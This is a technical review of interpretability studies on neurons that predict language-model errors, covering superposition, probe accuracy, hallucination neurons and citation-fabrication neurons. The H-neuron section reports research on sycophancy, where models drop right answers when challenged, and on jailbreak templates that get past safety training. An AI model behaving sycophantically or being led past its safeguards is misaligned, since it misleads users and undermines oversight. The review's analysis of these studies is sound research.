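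Any 500 of the independent neurons reach an AUROC of 0.94, so two probes with no neuron in common can both work well. Reading such a signal is also much easier than finding the neurons that carry it. With 200 wrong and 200 right answers, the standard error of each neuron's estimated effect is 0.1, as large as the effect, so a ranking of all the neurons in a model would be mostly noise. But the estimates would have the right sign for about 84% of these 1,000 neurons, and adding the neurons up with those signs would give an AUROC of about 0.94.

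*On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) cites several studies in which neuroscientists accurately decoded task information from populations of neurons with low individual selectivity.

"Spread out" here means spread over neurons. In the example with 1,000 equal neurons, the difference between wrong and right answers lies along one direction in activation space, the one that changes every neuron by the same small amount. Removing that direction would remove the whole difference between the averages, whereas setting ten neurons to zero removes 1% of it. Diffuse encoding therefore counts against editing a few neurons, but not necessarily against editing a direction or a sparse feature. (None of these AUROCs says whether either edit would produce a right answer.)

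### Superposition as a cause of spreading

A network may spread a signal over many neurons because it has more features to represent than it has neurons. A feature is roughly a property of the input, such as being in French. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studies this in small networks trained on synthetic data with known features. In one set-up, the network has to represent five features in two dimensions. Five equally spaced directions in a plane are 72° apart, so when one feature is active, its two neighbours also appear active, each at $\cos 72° \approx 0.31$ of the active feature's strength. The other two appear at $-0.81$, which the network's ReLU removes by turning negative numbers into zero.

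This interference is tolerable if the features are rarely active together. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022), which builds on the toy models, reports that they showed more superposition when inputs were sparser, and that small groups of features often settled into symmetrical arrangements. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives the conditions as far fewer active features than neurons at any one time, and far fewer neurons than features overall.

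An error signal may not meet these conditions. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), rare features are natural candidates for superposition, while frequent or safety-critical ones may need cleaner directions. A general signal that an answer is unreliable would be useful in much of what a model writes, so it might get a fairly clean direction. Features for specific causes of error, such as mixing up two people with the same surname, are rare and more likely to overlap with other features.

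Superposition lowers a neuron's contrast by making it polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated features. Suppose a neuron's activation is the sum of 21 features, each of which adds 1 when it is active. Twenty are unrelated to errors, and each is active on 10% of answers. The last is active on 30% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. This feature alone has an effect size of 0.52, but noise from the other twenty reduces the neuron's effect size to 0.14. Averaging 20 neurons that share only this feature raises the effect size to 0.41. Averaging more neurons cannot raise it above 0.52, because the feature itself is an unreliable sign of error. Silencing the neuron would also remove its contribution to the other twenty features, which would probably disrupt right answers.

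Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, found superposition in a real language model, Pythia 1B. They searched for neurons that respond to two-word expressions such as "social security" but not to either word in other combinations. Many single neurons seemed to do this almost perfectly, but on a much larger body of text they also responded to many unrelated phrases. For "social security", three such neurons in one layer also responded to other inputs, sometimes more strongly, yet their sum separated the expression almost perfectly from every other combination observed.

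Word pairs suit this scheme unusually well because only one pair can end at any token, so the features never occur together. An answer can have many properties at once, so an error signal may not separate as neatly. The weights also suggested that superposition is much more common in the first quarter of the layers than in later ones. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons in the middle layers that seemed to respond to a single property of the text, such as being in French or in the programming language Go.

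### Other explanations for low contrast

The table compares diffuse encoding with five other explanations. "Decomposition" means rewriting the activations as sparse features by dictionary learning.

| Explanation | Linear probe on the same activations | Measurement that would reveal it | Could decomposition help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuse encoding | Works | Removing the best neurons barely weakens the probe | Yes, if the signal follows a few directions |
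| Each neuron covers a few errors | Works | High precision, low recall; few neurons active per error | Only if the neurons also respond to other things |
| Averaging over tokens hides a brief signal | Weak | Separate scores for each token | Only when applied at the right token |
| The signal is in a range of values | Weak or fails | Error rate in each band of activation | Perhaps, if several features share the neuron |
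| The signal is in another component | Weak or fails | The same probe on attention outputs, the residual stream and other layers | Only when applied to that component |
| The model has no sign of the error | Fails | Every probe at chance, on enough data | No |

The case where each neuron covers a few errors is the hardest to tell from diffuse encoding, because the probe works in both. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of the feature "is an athlete". One neuron may predict it badly and several neurons well because the model has separate neurons for separate sports, not because of superposition. Errors could easily be a union of this kind, since a forgotten fact and a wrong minus sign are very different mistakes. Ten neurons, each active on a different tenth of the wrong answers and never on right ones, have an AUROC of only 0.55 each, but their sum separates the answers perfectly, and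 removing these ten would destroy the detector.

The pattern of activity also distinguishes a union, where each error strongly activates one neuron, from diffuse encoding, where each error slightly shifts a great many. This check doesn't work for a feature that combines several others. For example, a model may represent living female footballers with separate neurons for being alive, being female and football, which are all active together, as they would be in superposition.

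For single neurons, precision (how much of the neuron's activity falls on errors) and recall (how many of the errors activate it) are more informative than AUROC. High precision with low recall suggests a neuron for one kind of error, while low precision with high recall suggests a more general or polysemantic neuron. All the two-word neurons had higher recall than precision. The comparison set has to be broad. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that scored above 0.95 on a combined measure of precision and recall for the titles of scientific papers, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest were section headings, which were too rare among the randomly sampled comparison tokens to affect the score.

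Averaging can hide even a strong signal if it is brief. A neuron might have an effect size of 2 at one token of a 20-token answer and no effect at the others. Its AUROC at that token would be 0.92. After averaging over the whole answer, the effect size would be 0.45 (AUROC 0.62) if the noise is independent from token to token, and 0.1 (AUROC 0.53) if the noise is the same throughout the answer. Averaging would also weaken a sparse feature's signal, so the remedy is to score each position separately before trying any decomposition.

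A neuron can also have the same average activation on wrong and right answers but a different distribution. For example, a neuron might track how familiar a name is. The model might decline to answer about names it doesn't recognise, answer correctly about famous ones, and invent answers about names in between. If refusals count as acceptable, errors lie in the middle of the neuron's range, with acceptable answers on both sides. The mean difference could be zero and the AUROC 0.5, and a linear probe would gain little from this neuron. Computing the error rate in separate bands of activation would show the pattern.

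In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) edit a concept by setting a component to zero only when its value lies within $\mu \pm 2.5\sigma$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the component's mean and standard deviation for that concept. They applied this to 30% of the components of a late layer's hidden state in Llama-3.2-3B. On a set of news articles, accuracy on the target topic fell by about 93 percentage points with both range-limited and full zeroing. Accuracy on the other topics fell by 48 points with range-limited zeroing and 66 with full zeroing. Range-limited zeroing also damaged ordinary text prediction much less.

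A loss of 48 points on topics the edit was supposed to leave alone is still severe, and the ranges are less distinct than the title suggests. For emotions in the same model, 42% of the comparisons between two concepts showed more than 75% overlap, and only 4% showed less than 25%. The components are hidden-state entries, not feed-forward neurons, and the concepts are topics and emotions, so it is an open question whether errors occupy ranges at all. Haider and colleagues report that restricting the edit to a range also reduces side effects when the units are sparse features, which suggests that decomposition doesn't always make ranges unnecessary.

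The signal may also be in a component that nobody measured, such as an attention head. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested which neurons GPT-2 XL uses, rather than which ones merely encode a concept. They ran a prompt such as "The year after 2023 is" but replaced a neuron's value with its value from the same prompt about the year 2000. If the model gets the year from that neuron, it should output 2001.

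The experimenters found no task on which changing one neuron changed the answer as predicted. Neurons whose activity closely followed the relevant words had far more effect than random ones, and in the first layer the top 20% of them accounted for 80% of the layer's effect. But that is still hundreds of neurons, and in middle and later layers the effect appeared only when the experimenters changed several consecutive layers together. They suggest also looking at attention heads and the residual stream. More recently, 4 to 32 neurons were enough to switch on tasks in Qwen 3, which suggests that the number needed depends a good deal on the model, the task and how the neurons are chosen.

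Finally, the model's activations may contain no sign of its error. If its training data repeated a misconception often enough, the model may produce it the same way it produces a fact. Decomposition cannot help then, because it computes sparse features from the activations and cannot add information they lack. This explanation is also the hardest to confirm. With 200 wrong and 200 right answers, a probe's AUROC on new data has a standard error of about 0.03 near chance, so a weak signal would go unnoticed. Even if one probe finds nothing, a probe at another layer or token, or a non-linear one, might still find a signal.

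### Where a model's signs of its own errors are

*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* gives an idea of how often a model has a usable sign of its error, and at which tokens. Gemma 3 27B answered 7,227 TriviaQA questions, 75.5% of them correctly. The experimenters then showed it each answer again and asked whether it was correct. The model labeled 98% of its right answers correct, but also 68% of its wrong ones. It still had a sign of the error for some of those wrong answers, because it changed 27% of them when asked for a second answer.

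A probe trained on the residual stream at the line break just after the answer predicted the model's coming verdict with an AUROC of 0.986. This token comes before the request to verify, so the request cannot affect the activations there. The verdict is often wrong, so this figure does not measure how well the probe detects errors. The probe's score had a correlation of 0.91 with the strength of the verdict and only 0.46 with whether the answer was right. Successful corrections were harder still to predict. Among 856 wrong answers that the model later changed, a probe at the same token predicted which new answers would be right with an AUROC of 0.61.

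To find out which tokens the model relies on, the experimenters ran two experiments using 1,000 questions. They measured sensitivity as $d'$, the gap between the approval rates for right and wrong answers in units of standard deviations, which is zero when the model approves both equally often. In the first experiment, they replaced the answer's token vectors with averages, which lowered $d'$ from 1.17 to 0.09, and then restored the original residual stream at a single token and layer. In the second, they left the answer intact, with $d'$ at 1.20, and replaced the residual stream at a single token and layer with its average. A probe could predict the verdict at every position in the table.

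| Token | Highest $d'$ after restoring it alone | $d'$ after ablating it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Last token of the answer | 1.23 (layer 15) | −0.21 (layer 22) |
| Line break after the answer | 0.89 (layer 30) | Within 0.06 of normal at every layer |
| Two tokens further on | No recovery | Within 0.03 of normal at every layer |
| Last token of the prompt | 1.25 (layer 35) | 0.0 (layers 40 to 60) |

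At the tokens shortly after the line break, a probe can read the verdict, but the model apparently doesn't use that information. Editing a neuron at those tokens because it predicts the verdict would probably achieve nothing. Ablating the line break itself also has no effect, but this doesn't show that it is irrelevant, because restoring it recovers most of the model's sensitivity.

At layer 27, ablating the last answer token alone leaves $d'$ at 0.82, and ablating the line break as well lowers it to 0.31. The two positions carry overlapping information, so ablating the line break makes a difference only when the answer token is also ablated. Qwen 2.5 7B showed the same pattern at layer 15, with values of 0.93 and 0.45. Similarly, if silencing a neuron at one token changes nothing, another token may be carrying the same information.

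These ablations replace the whole residual stream at a token (5,376 numbers in Gemma), so they show redundancy between tokens but not how many neurons carry the signal at any one token. A comparison between tasks is a little more informative. A second verdict probe, trained on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, had a direction nearly perpendicular to the trivia probe's (cosine 0.13) but still predicted the trivia verdicts with an AUROC of 0.934. Very different weightings of the same activations can therefore read the verdict, as one would expect if the signal were spread across many neurons. The trivia probe mostly failed on the sentence task, with an AUROC of 0.587, so a probe that works on one kind of question may be nearly useless on another.

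### Selective units need not be important

Neither high nor low contrast proves whether a neuron matters. The best evidence comes from image classifiers. Morcos and colleagues gave each unit a selectivity index like the one for wrong and right answers, except that theirs compared the class that activates the unit most with all the other classes. They then set each unit to zero and measured how much the network's performance dropped. In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095. In a convolutional network for the CIFAR-10 images it was −0.428, so removing the more selective units tended to do less harm. The early layers produced most of that negative correlation, and later layers showed no relationship.

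Morcos and colleagues got much the same result when they repeated the analysis with mutual information instead of the index. The index gives a low score to a unit with a little information about every class, which might have explained the original result, but mutual information counts that information.

A more serious objection is that ablating units one at a time underestimates the importance of redundant ones, as the line break in Gemma shows. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) raise this objection in *Selectivity considered harmful* and cite another group's experiments, in which removing many units together suggested that selectivity was beneficial. Leavitt and Morcos avoided the problem by training networks with an extra term in the objective that raises or lowers selectivity. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) summarises their finding that networks don't need to learn class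 selectivity and that learning it can impair them. Timing may matter, since *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that selectivity is important for learning in the first passes through the training data.

The correlations from vision may not carry over, because image networks are trained to output classes, while language models are not trained to report their errors. But the gap between selectivity and importance also appears in language models. Gurnee and colleagues silenced single neurons that were active almost exclusively on French text. In a model with 70 million parameters, this raised the prediction loss on French by 8% on average. In one with 6.9 billion parameters, silencing a comparable neuron raised it by 0.2%.

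## Hallucination neurons: the claim and its replications

In December 2025, Gao and colleagues reported that fewer than one in a thousand of a language model's neurons are enough to predict whether it is answering a question wrongly. They called these H-neurons, short for hallucination-associated neurons, and found that scaling them up or down changes how readily the model goes along with misleading or harmful prompts. Two 2026 studies, one by Vaddi and Vaddi and the other by Cavus and colleagues, repeated the selection procedure with some changes and also measured whether editing the neurons changes the model's accuracy. Both confirmed that such neurons predict errors, but neither found that suppressing them produces more right answers.

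### The original result

Gao and colleagues tested six instruction-tuned models from the Mistral, Gemma and Llama families. For each model, they selected neurons with an L1 probe trained on CETT scores from answers to TriviaQA questions. They then tested the probe on new TriviaQA questions, NQ-Open (general questions from the web), BioASQ (biomedical questions) and questions about invented entities. The factual test sets contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

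On TriviaQA, the probe for Mistral-7B classified 78.4% of the answers correctly, compared with 61.7% for a probe on the same number of randomly chosen neurons. If the probes' scores were normally distributed with equal spread, these accuracies would correspond to AUROCs of about 0.87 and 0.66. Selecting the neurons clearly helps, but even a few random ones beat guessing by almost 12 points. For Llama-3.1-8B, detection was weak on the questions about invented entities.

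Gao and colleagues also tested whether the neurons predict errors before instruction tuning, the training stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They applied the probes, unchanged, to the base versions of the six models. The AUROC was above chance for every model on all three factual question sets, and it exceeded 0.86 on TriviaQA for the Mistral models. Gao and colleagues then ranked the neurons by how much instruction tuning changed their weights, from 0 (most changed) to 1 (least changed), so an average neuron would be at 0.5. The H-neurons averaged about 0.97 in Mistral-Small and somewhat above 0.58 in the Gemma and Llama models. Instruction tuning therefore changed them less than most other neurons in Mistral-Small, but in the Gemma and Llama models it may have changed them about as much as ordinary neurons.

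### What the scaling experiments measured

Gao and colleagues believe that H-neurons encode over-compliance, a tendency to give users what they ask for even when the honest response would be to object or admit ignorance. On this view, a model hallucinates because it has been asked for an answer and gives one. To test this, they multiplied the neurons' activations by factors $\alpha$ between 0 and 3 and measured compliance on four benchmarks.

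| Benchmark | Prompt | What counts as compliance |
|---|---|---|
| FalseQA | A question with a false premise | Answering without correcting the premise |
| FaithEval | Made-up information and a question about it | Choosing the answer that the information supports |
| Sycophancy | A challenge to the model's first answer | Replacing a right answer with a wrong one |
| Jailbreak | One of 390 forbidden questions, in a template designed to get past safety training | Giving harmful information |

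They report that the neurons promoted compliance on all four. Factual accuracy on ordinary questions is not one of these outcomes. They considered it only when choosing the probe's penalty, to protect the model's abilities, and they claim no gain in accuracy in their conclusions.

The sycophancy benchmark comes closest to measuring corrections, but it counts only changes from right answers to wrong ones. Suppose a model first gets 60 of 100 questions right. When challenged, it abandons 12 right answers and corrects 10 wrong ones, and ends up with 58. With its H-neurons suppressed, it abandons only 6 right answers but also corrects only 3 wrong ones, and ends up with 57. The compliance rate has halved, from 20% to 10%, while final accuracy has dropped slightly. Lower compliance on FaithEval has a drawback too, since a model answering questions about a supplied document is supposed to follow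 it.

The scaling might simply be damaging the model, and the methods that Gao and colleagues describe for these experiments don't include a control with random neurons to test for this. But damage should have different effects on different benchmarks. A damaged model would probably give less harmful information and choose the made-up answer less often, which lowers compliance on Jailbreak and FaithEval. It would also miss more false premises and abandon more right answers, which raises compliance on the other two benchmarks. An effect in the same direction on all four is therefore better evidence for something like a disposition to comply than an effect on any one of them would be.

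The size of the effect at different values of $\alpha$ is harder to interpret. Gao and colleagues show that scaling a neuron's activation scales its contribution by nearly the same factor:

$$\text{CETT}_j(\alpha) = \frac{\alpha\,\lVert z_j w_j\rVert_2}{\lVert h + (\alpha-1)\,z_j w_j\rVert_2} \approx \alpha\,\text{CETT}_j$$

The approximation works because one neuron contributes very little to its layer's output. But scaling the neuron changes that output in proportion to $\alpha - 1$, so tripling its activation has twice the effect on the output that silencing it does. For this reason alone, it would be unsurprising if amplification had a larger effect than suppression.

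The compliance account also fits two findings poorly. First, detection was weak in Llama-3.1-8B on questions about invented entities. These questions have no true answer to recall, so a neuron that pushes the model to answer even when it doesn't know the answer should be especially useful there. Second, the probes already work on base models, which have not been trained to obey users. Gao and colleagues explain this by arguing that next-token prediction rewards a fluent continuation whether or not it is true. That is possible, but a neuron that merely responds to unfamiliar names would also predict errors both before and after instruction tuning.

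They caution that simply suppressing or amplifying the neurons is not enough for effective control, and that better interventions would have to reduce hallucinations without making the model less helpful.

### Predicting errors on new questions

The finding that a few neurons can predict errors on questions outside the training set has replicated well. Cavus and colleagues selected two to nine neurons in Gemma 3 4B and its medical variant, MedGemma 4B. On new questions, these neurons predicted errors with AUROCs of 0.81 and 0.74 for TriviaQA, 0.97 and 0.96 for BioASQ, and 0.63 and 0.61 for NQ-Open. Vaddi and Vaddi trained and tested probes on TriviaQA in five non-Gemma models and found a mean AUROC of 0.86.

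Cavus and colleagues say that their detection results exceed the original ones on TriviaQA and BioASQ, but they compare two different measures. Their "gap" of 0.311 on TriviaQA is the AUROC minus 0.5, while the original gap of 0.149 is a difference in accuracy, apparently between selected and random neurons. They don't report how well random neurons detect errors in their own models, so it's unclear whether their selection improves on random neurons by more or less than the original selection did.

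Random neurons perform about as well as selected ones when the sets are large enough. In the medical study by Vankadaru and colleagues, 500 random neurons from the best layer came within 0.007 of the best probe's AUROC in all four models (0.859 against 0.863 in Llama 3.1). Selected neurons had a clear advantage only in sets of fewer than about 50. Derogar Odolou and colleagues found the same pattern with general knowledge. Several thousand neurons drawn at random from all layers had a slightly higher average AUROC than the same number of selected neurons (0.829 against 0.825 in Mistral, with somewhat larger differences in Qwen and Llama). In sets of 4 to 256, the selected neurons did better on TriviaQA in every model, especially in the smallest sets.

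So "fewer than 0.1% of neurons" describes how many neurons a detector needs, while these results suggest that a great many neurons carry the signal. This matters little to someone who wants a small detector that uses little compute, but a good deal to someone who hopes to remove errors by silencing the neurons on the list.

### Transfer to other kinds of questions

The two replications seem to disagree on whether the neurons generalize to other kinds of questions. Cavus and colleagues trained a probe on each of their three question sets and tested it on the other two. All six transfers in Gemma 3 4B were better than chance, with a mean AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.83 for probes tested on the set they were trained on. The TriviaQA probe did better on BioASQ (0.87) than on TriviaQA (0.81).

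Vaddi and Vaddi used six tasks and found much poorer transfer. Probes had a mean AUROC of 0.783 on the task they were trained on and 0.563 on other tasks, with a drop of at least 0.16 in every model. The table gives averages over the five models.

| Task | Form of the answer | Probe trained on this task | Probe trained on TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | Free text | 0.861 | 0.861 |
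| Law: which holding fits a case | One of five options | 0.796 | 0.582 |
| Finance: the sentiment of a sentence | One of three labels | 0.811 | 0.617 |
| School science | One of four options | 0.802 | 0.604 |
| Moral judgement | One of two labels | 0.846 | 0.634 |
| Code: whether it has a security flaw | One of two labels | 0.585 | 0.510 |

The results are compatible because the studies tested very different kinds of transfer. TriviaQA, BioASQ and NQ-Open all consist largely of short factual questions, and a model that hasn't learned a singer's birthplace is in much the same position as one that hasn't learned a gene's function. Judging the sentiment of a sentence or finding a flaw in a program is a very different task. Cavus and colleagues' ten-out-of-ten filter probably also makes errors easier to detect on every dataset.

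Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that different domains of knowledge involve different hallucination neurons. Their experiment can't establish that, because the subject, the type of task and the answer format all change together. The best transfer was between law and science, at 0.70 in one direction and 0.72 in the other. They suggest that both subjects rely on structured reasoning, but these are also the two tasks where the model picks from four or five options.

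Some transfers were far worse than chance. In Nemotron-4B, the probe trained on code had an AUROC of 0.210 on moral judgements, so it tended to give higher error scores to right answers than to wrong ones. In Phi-3.5, the probe trained on law scored 0.256 on the same task. The test sets had 66 and 192 answers, respectively. If the classes were about equal in size, both values are at least four standard errors below 0.5, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Vaddi and Vaddi interpret these results as a sign that a neuron involved in errors on one task can be involved in right answers on another.

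A bias towards one answer could have the same effect. For example, a model might say "yes" in all 50 cases where "yes" is right, and also in 20 of the 50 cases where "no" is right. All 20 of its errors are then "yes" answers, compared with 50 of its 80 right answers. A neuron that is active whenever the model is about to say "yes" has an AUROC of 0.69 for errors on this task, although it tracks only which answer the model gives. On a task where the model overuses "no" to the same degree, the neuron's AUROC is 0.31. Answer bias would fit the transfer from code to moral judgements particularly well, since both tasks have two possible answers. Comparing wrong and right answers separately within the model's "yes" answers and its "no" answers would show whether any error signal remains.

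Vankadaru and colleagues used only medical questions, so their results partly test whether the subject matters. For Llama 3.1, a probe trained on one set of multiple-choice exam questions scored 0.76 on another such set, almost as well as a probe trained on that set (0.79). On expert-labelled questions about research abstracts, it scored 0.63, compared with 0.83 for a probe trained on them. The abstract probe scored only 0.56 and 0.54 on the two exam sets. Probes can therefore transfer poorly even within one subject. The form of the question doesn't fully explain this, because the first exam probe scored 0.86 on another set of abstract questions, which was automatically generated and included only 89 wrong answers.

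The overall drop in transfer is more trustworthy than any single cell in Vaddi and Vaddi's tables. The test sets had between 26 and 264 answers, and the main results and robustness checks differ widely for some of the same cells. For Llama on financial sentiment, the AUROC is 0.890 in one and 0.662 in the other. Averaged over all 30 model-task combinations, however, the within-task results are almost identical, at 0.78 and 0.79.

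A probe can also rank answers better than chance on a new dataset but have the wrong cut-off for it. The BioASQ probe in Gemma had an AUROC of 0.63 on TriviaQA, but its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on wrong and on right answers) was 0.502, about the same as guessing. This usually happens because all the scores shift, so that nearly every answer falls on the same side of the cut-off. A small number of labelled answers from the new dataset might be enough to correct the cut-off, whereas an AUROC near 0.5 would require a new probe.

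Derogar Odolou and colleagues used an easier test, since they transferred only the list of neurons and not the weights. Neurons chosen on CounterFact, a collection of simple facts, predicted errors on TriviaQA with AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.80, and on TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, with AUROCs of 0.67 to 0.74. These results show that the listed neurons contain usable information about errors on other factual questions. Large random sets do as well, so the results are weak evidence that these particular neurons are special.

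### Five checks on the choice of neurons

Cavus and colleagues propose five checks that any claim to have located a behaviour in a few neurons should pass. They applied them to the neurons selected in Gemma 3 4B. (The list for TriviaQA comes from a second run, which selected ten neurons instead of nine.)

| Check | Sign of a problem | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with neurons that the probe didn't select | More than about 30% of the neurons have a correlation above 0.7 | 19 of 22 neurons |
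| Agreement between lists from resampled data | Mean Jaccard similarity below 0.7 | 0.47 on TriviaQA, 0.69 on BioASQ, 0.45 on NQ-Open |
| Share of the L1 list found at the top of an L2 ranking | Below 50% | 10%, 25% and 0% |
| Suppression compared with random neurons in the same layers | No additional effect | Accuracy of 0.472 against 0.482 on TriviaQA |
| Overlap between question sets and between models | Jaccard similarity at or near zero | 0.29 for TriviaQA and BioASQ, 0.08 for TriviaQA and NQ-Open, 0 for BioASQ and NQ-Open |

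The first three checks all suggest that the selected neurons have substitutes. Correlation between neurons can produce all three results, so they are not three independent failures.

The cut-offs are also rules of thumb, as Cavus and colleagues acknowledge, and they are strict for short lists. Two lists of four neurons that share three have a Jaccard similarity of only 0.6 and would fail. At a similarity of 0.47, two lists of ten share about six neurons, which is a reasonable overlap when selecting from 348,160 candidates.

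The overlap between question sets is some evidence for hallucination neurons. The lists for TriviaQA and BioASQ share four neurons, while random lists of the same length would share about 0.0002 on average. Gemma's TriviaQA list and MedGemma's BioASQ list share three. One neuron in layer 16 appears in all three lists. But random selection from the whole model is an easy standard to beat. A probe will always select neurons that are active and vary from answer to answer, and these may be similar across question sets whatever the probe is trained to predict. A fairer comparison would use random neurons with similar activity. Cavus and colleagues suggest silencing the layer-16 neuron by itself, but they haven't done so.

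The correlations are the most important result for anyone who wants to edit the neurons, because a small effect from silencing one neuron might mean only that correlated neurons compensated for it. The natural next step would be to silence each selected neuron together with its correlates. Cavus and colleagues leave for future work a related experiment that uses correlated neurons as the control group. Neurons with correlated activations can still write in different directions, so correlation alone doesn't prove that one can replace another.

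### Whether suppression corrects wrong answers

Vaddi and Vaddi scaled the selected neurons by factors from 0 to 3 in three models, using 200 new questions from each task. Silencing the neurons raised the rate of wrong answers by 0.0019 (p = 0.316), or about 7 answers in 3,600. Tripling them lowered the rate by 0.0006. Scaling random neurons the same way had practically no effect.

This null result is fairly informative. If the significance test compared the 18 combinations of model and task, the 95% confidence interval for silencing runs from about 0.2 percentage points fewer errors to 0.6 points more. A useful average reduction in errors is therefore very unlikely, at least for these models and tasks. The figures are net rates, so silencing may have corrected some answers and disrupted as many others, but that would not improve accuracy either.

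Cavus and colleagues found a statistically significant effect, using 500 questions per condition and five random seeds. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Model and questions | No edit | Selected neurons silenced | Selected neurons doubled | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | 0.496 | 0.472 | 0.490 | 0.482 |
| MedGemma 4B, BioASQ | 0.486 | 0.477 | 0.467 | 0.504 |

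They interpret this as support for the original claim of causal control. But silencing the supposed hallucination neurons and doubling them both lowered accuracy in both models. Silencing them in Gemma led to about 12 fewer right answers per 500 questions. If the neurons were driving the model towards wrong answers, silencing them should have raised accuracy, and only doubling them should have lowered it.

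The evidence that the selected neurons matter more than random ones is also weak. Editing random neurons in Gemma reduced the number of right answers by about 7 per 500, so the selected neurons account for a difference of only 5. In MedGemma, the random edit changed accuracy by 1.8 points and the selected one by only 0.9, in the opposite direction. McNemar's significance test compares the model with the selected neurons silenced to the unedited model, not to the randomly edited one. The test counts the questions that changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong. Those counts would be the most useful results to have, but only the p-values were published, below 0.001 for Gemma and 0.026 for MedGemma.

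The two replications disagree less about the effect of editing than their conclusions suggest. A loss of 2.4 points on TriviaQA and no change on five other tasks would average 0.4 points across all six, which is within the interval for Vaddi and Vaddi's result. The small effect they measured from silencing was also toward more errors. Tasks with a few fixed options may be especially hard to influence with a small edit, because the output changes only if another option scores higher than the model's original choice. Both sets of results are consistent with an edit that slightly reduces accuracy on factual questions and has almost no effect on other tasks.

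One plausible reason for slight harm is that Cavus and colleagues included every neuron with a non-zero weight in the probe, whereas Gao and colleagues kept only those with positive weights. A neuron with a negative weight is often more active on right answers, so silencing it could well make the model worse. Another possibility is general damage, which Cavus and colleagues say they can't rule out because they didn't test the model's other abilities.

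The other reason is that suppression may turn answers into refusals, as the compliance account would predict. A model with a weaker tendency to answer should say "I don't know" more often, but it shouldn't gain facts it lacks. It might also decline some questions it would otherwise have answered correctly. Since Cavus and colleagues score refusals as incorrect, replacing a wrong answer with "I don't know" leaves accuracy unchanged, while replacing a right answer lowers it. Suppression could therefore reduce false statements and still look harmful on this measure. Counting right answers, wrong answers and refusals separately would settle the matter, and would test Gao and colleagues' claim more fairly than accuracy alone.

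The medical study's results are consistent with the replications. Vankadaru and colleagues steered selected and random neurons in the layer where detection worked best. Steering the selected neurons changed the model's output by 0.012, compared with 0.008 for the random ones, and the 95% interval for the difference (−0.0002 to 0.0096) just includes zero. Stronger steering didn't make right answers more likely. The selected neurons showed no significant advantage over the controls in any of the 16 combinations of model and question set, although some combinations had fewer than 50 wrong answers and could have missed even a fairly large effect.

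H-neurons pass the first of the four tests for an error-correcting target because they predict errors on new questions. Their predictions carry over to other short factual questions but mostly not to different kinds of tasks. Nobody has shown that editing them reliably changes factual errors more than editing random neurons does, or that it corrects more answers than it disrupts. This may be partly because "wrong answer" covers too many different failures for one set of neurons to account for. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) therefore looks for separate neurons for each field of a fabricated reference.

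## Neuron interventions on narrower errors, and better ways to choose neurons

A bibliographic reference has several parts, and a model can generate a correct title with made-up authors. This makes references useful for finding neurons tied to one narrow kind of error. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* reports that silencing the neurons selected for each part improves accuracy. If editing error-correlated neurons can correct errors at all, references should be a favourable case.

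### Neurons for fabricated citations

Nine models wrote 108,000 references from memory on 50 computer science topics. The experimenters checked each reference against OpenAlex, a database of scholarly works, and had a language model with web search recheck the doubtful cases. They labeled the title, authors, year, venue and DOI (a paper's permanent identifier) separately. Two human annotators agreed with 93% of 200 sampled labels. The neuron experiments used Qwen2.5-32B. When asked for fifteen references at a time, this model got 54% of the DOIs right, about 40% of the titles, years and venues, and 13% of the author lists.

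It is odd for a model to get more identifiers right than titles, and the checking procedure may partly explain this. The look-up starts from the DOI if there is one. If the model attaches another paper's DOI to a real title, the look-up finds the other paper, and the title may count as the error. The web search presumably catches many such cases.

To see whether the fields share an error signal, the experimenters fed the finished references back into the model and trained a linear probe on the residual stream at each field's tokens. On new topics, the probes detected errors in their own fields with AUROCs from 0.81 to 0.92, but their AUROCs on other fields were between 0.46 and 0.59, close to chance. A wholly invented reference is wrong in every field, so the probes should have transferred better if the model had a strong general signal of fabrication.

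However, the probes may partly have learned which words tend to appear in wrong fields. The probe for years worked best at layer 2 of 64, where the model has done very little computation, and the probe for authors had an AUROC of 0.89 even at layer 8, its early low point. Some years and surnames are probably more common in invented references than in real ones, and a probe that has learned surnames would not work on DOIs. The separation between fields also depends on the model, since transfer between fields was noticeably better in Mistral-Small-24B.

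The search for neurons started from the CETT scores of all 1,769,472 neurons, averaged over the field's tokens. The experimenters fitted an elastic net for each field. Because such lists change from sample to sample, they repeated the fit on 20 random subsamples, each half the size of the data, and kept only neurons that appeared in more than 60% of the fits and had positive weights. This method, stability selection, comes with a bound on the expected number of false selections:

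$$E[V] \le \frac{q^2}{(2\pi - 1)\,p}$$

Here $q$ is the average number of neurons that one fit selects, $\pi$ is the threshold and $p$ is the number of candidates. With a threshold of 0.6, the bound stays below one if the average fit selects fewer than about 595 neurons. The experimenters also repeated the procedure with shuffled labels, and no neuron passed. These lists are therefore more trustworthy than the output of a single L1 fit, but the procedure only shows that the neurons correlate with errors.

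For the interventions, the experimenters multiplied the selected neurons by a factor between 0 and 4 while the model wrote new references on ten of the topics. Each set of neurons was selected for one field, and the table shows the percentage of correct entries in that field.

| Field | Neurons | No edit | Silenced | Halved | Doubled | Quadrupled | Random neurons silenced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
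| Title | 224 | 76.3 | 82.8 | 76.5 | 73.2 | 4.7 | 59.9 |
| Authors | 78 | 17.5 | 23.7 | 24.2 | 13.3 | 8.5 | 15.3 |
| Year | 129 | 48.5 | 46.5 | 44.3 | 40.6 | 27.7 | 40.8 |
| Venue | 51 | 41.2 | 35.1 | 41.1 | 38.9 | 31.6 | 35.2 |
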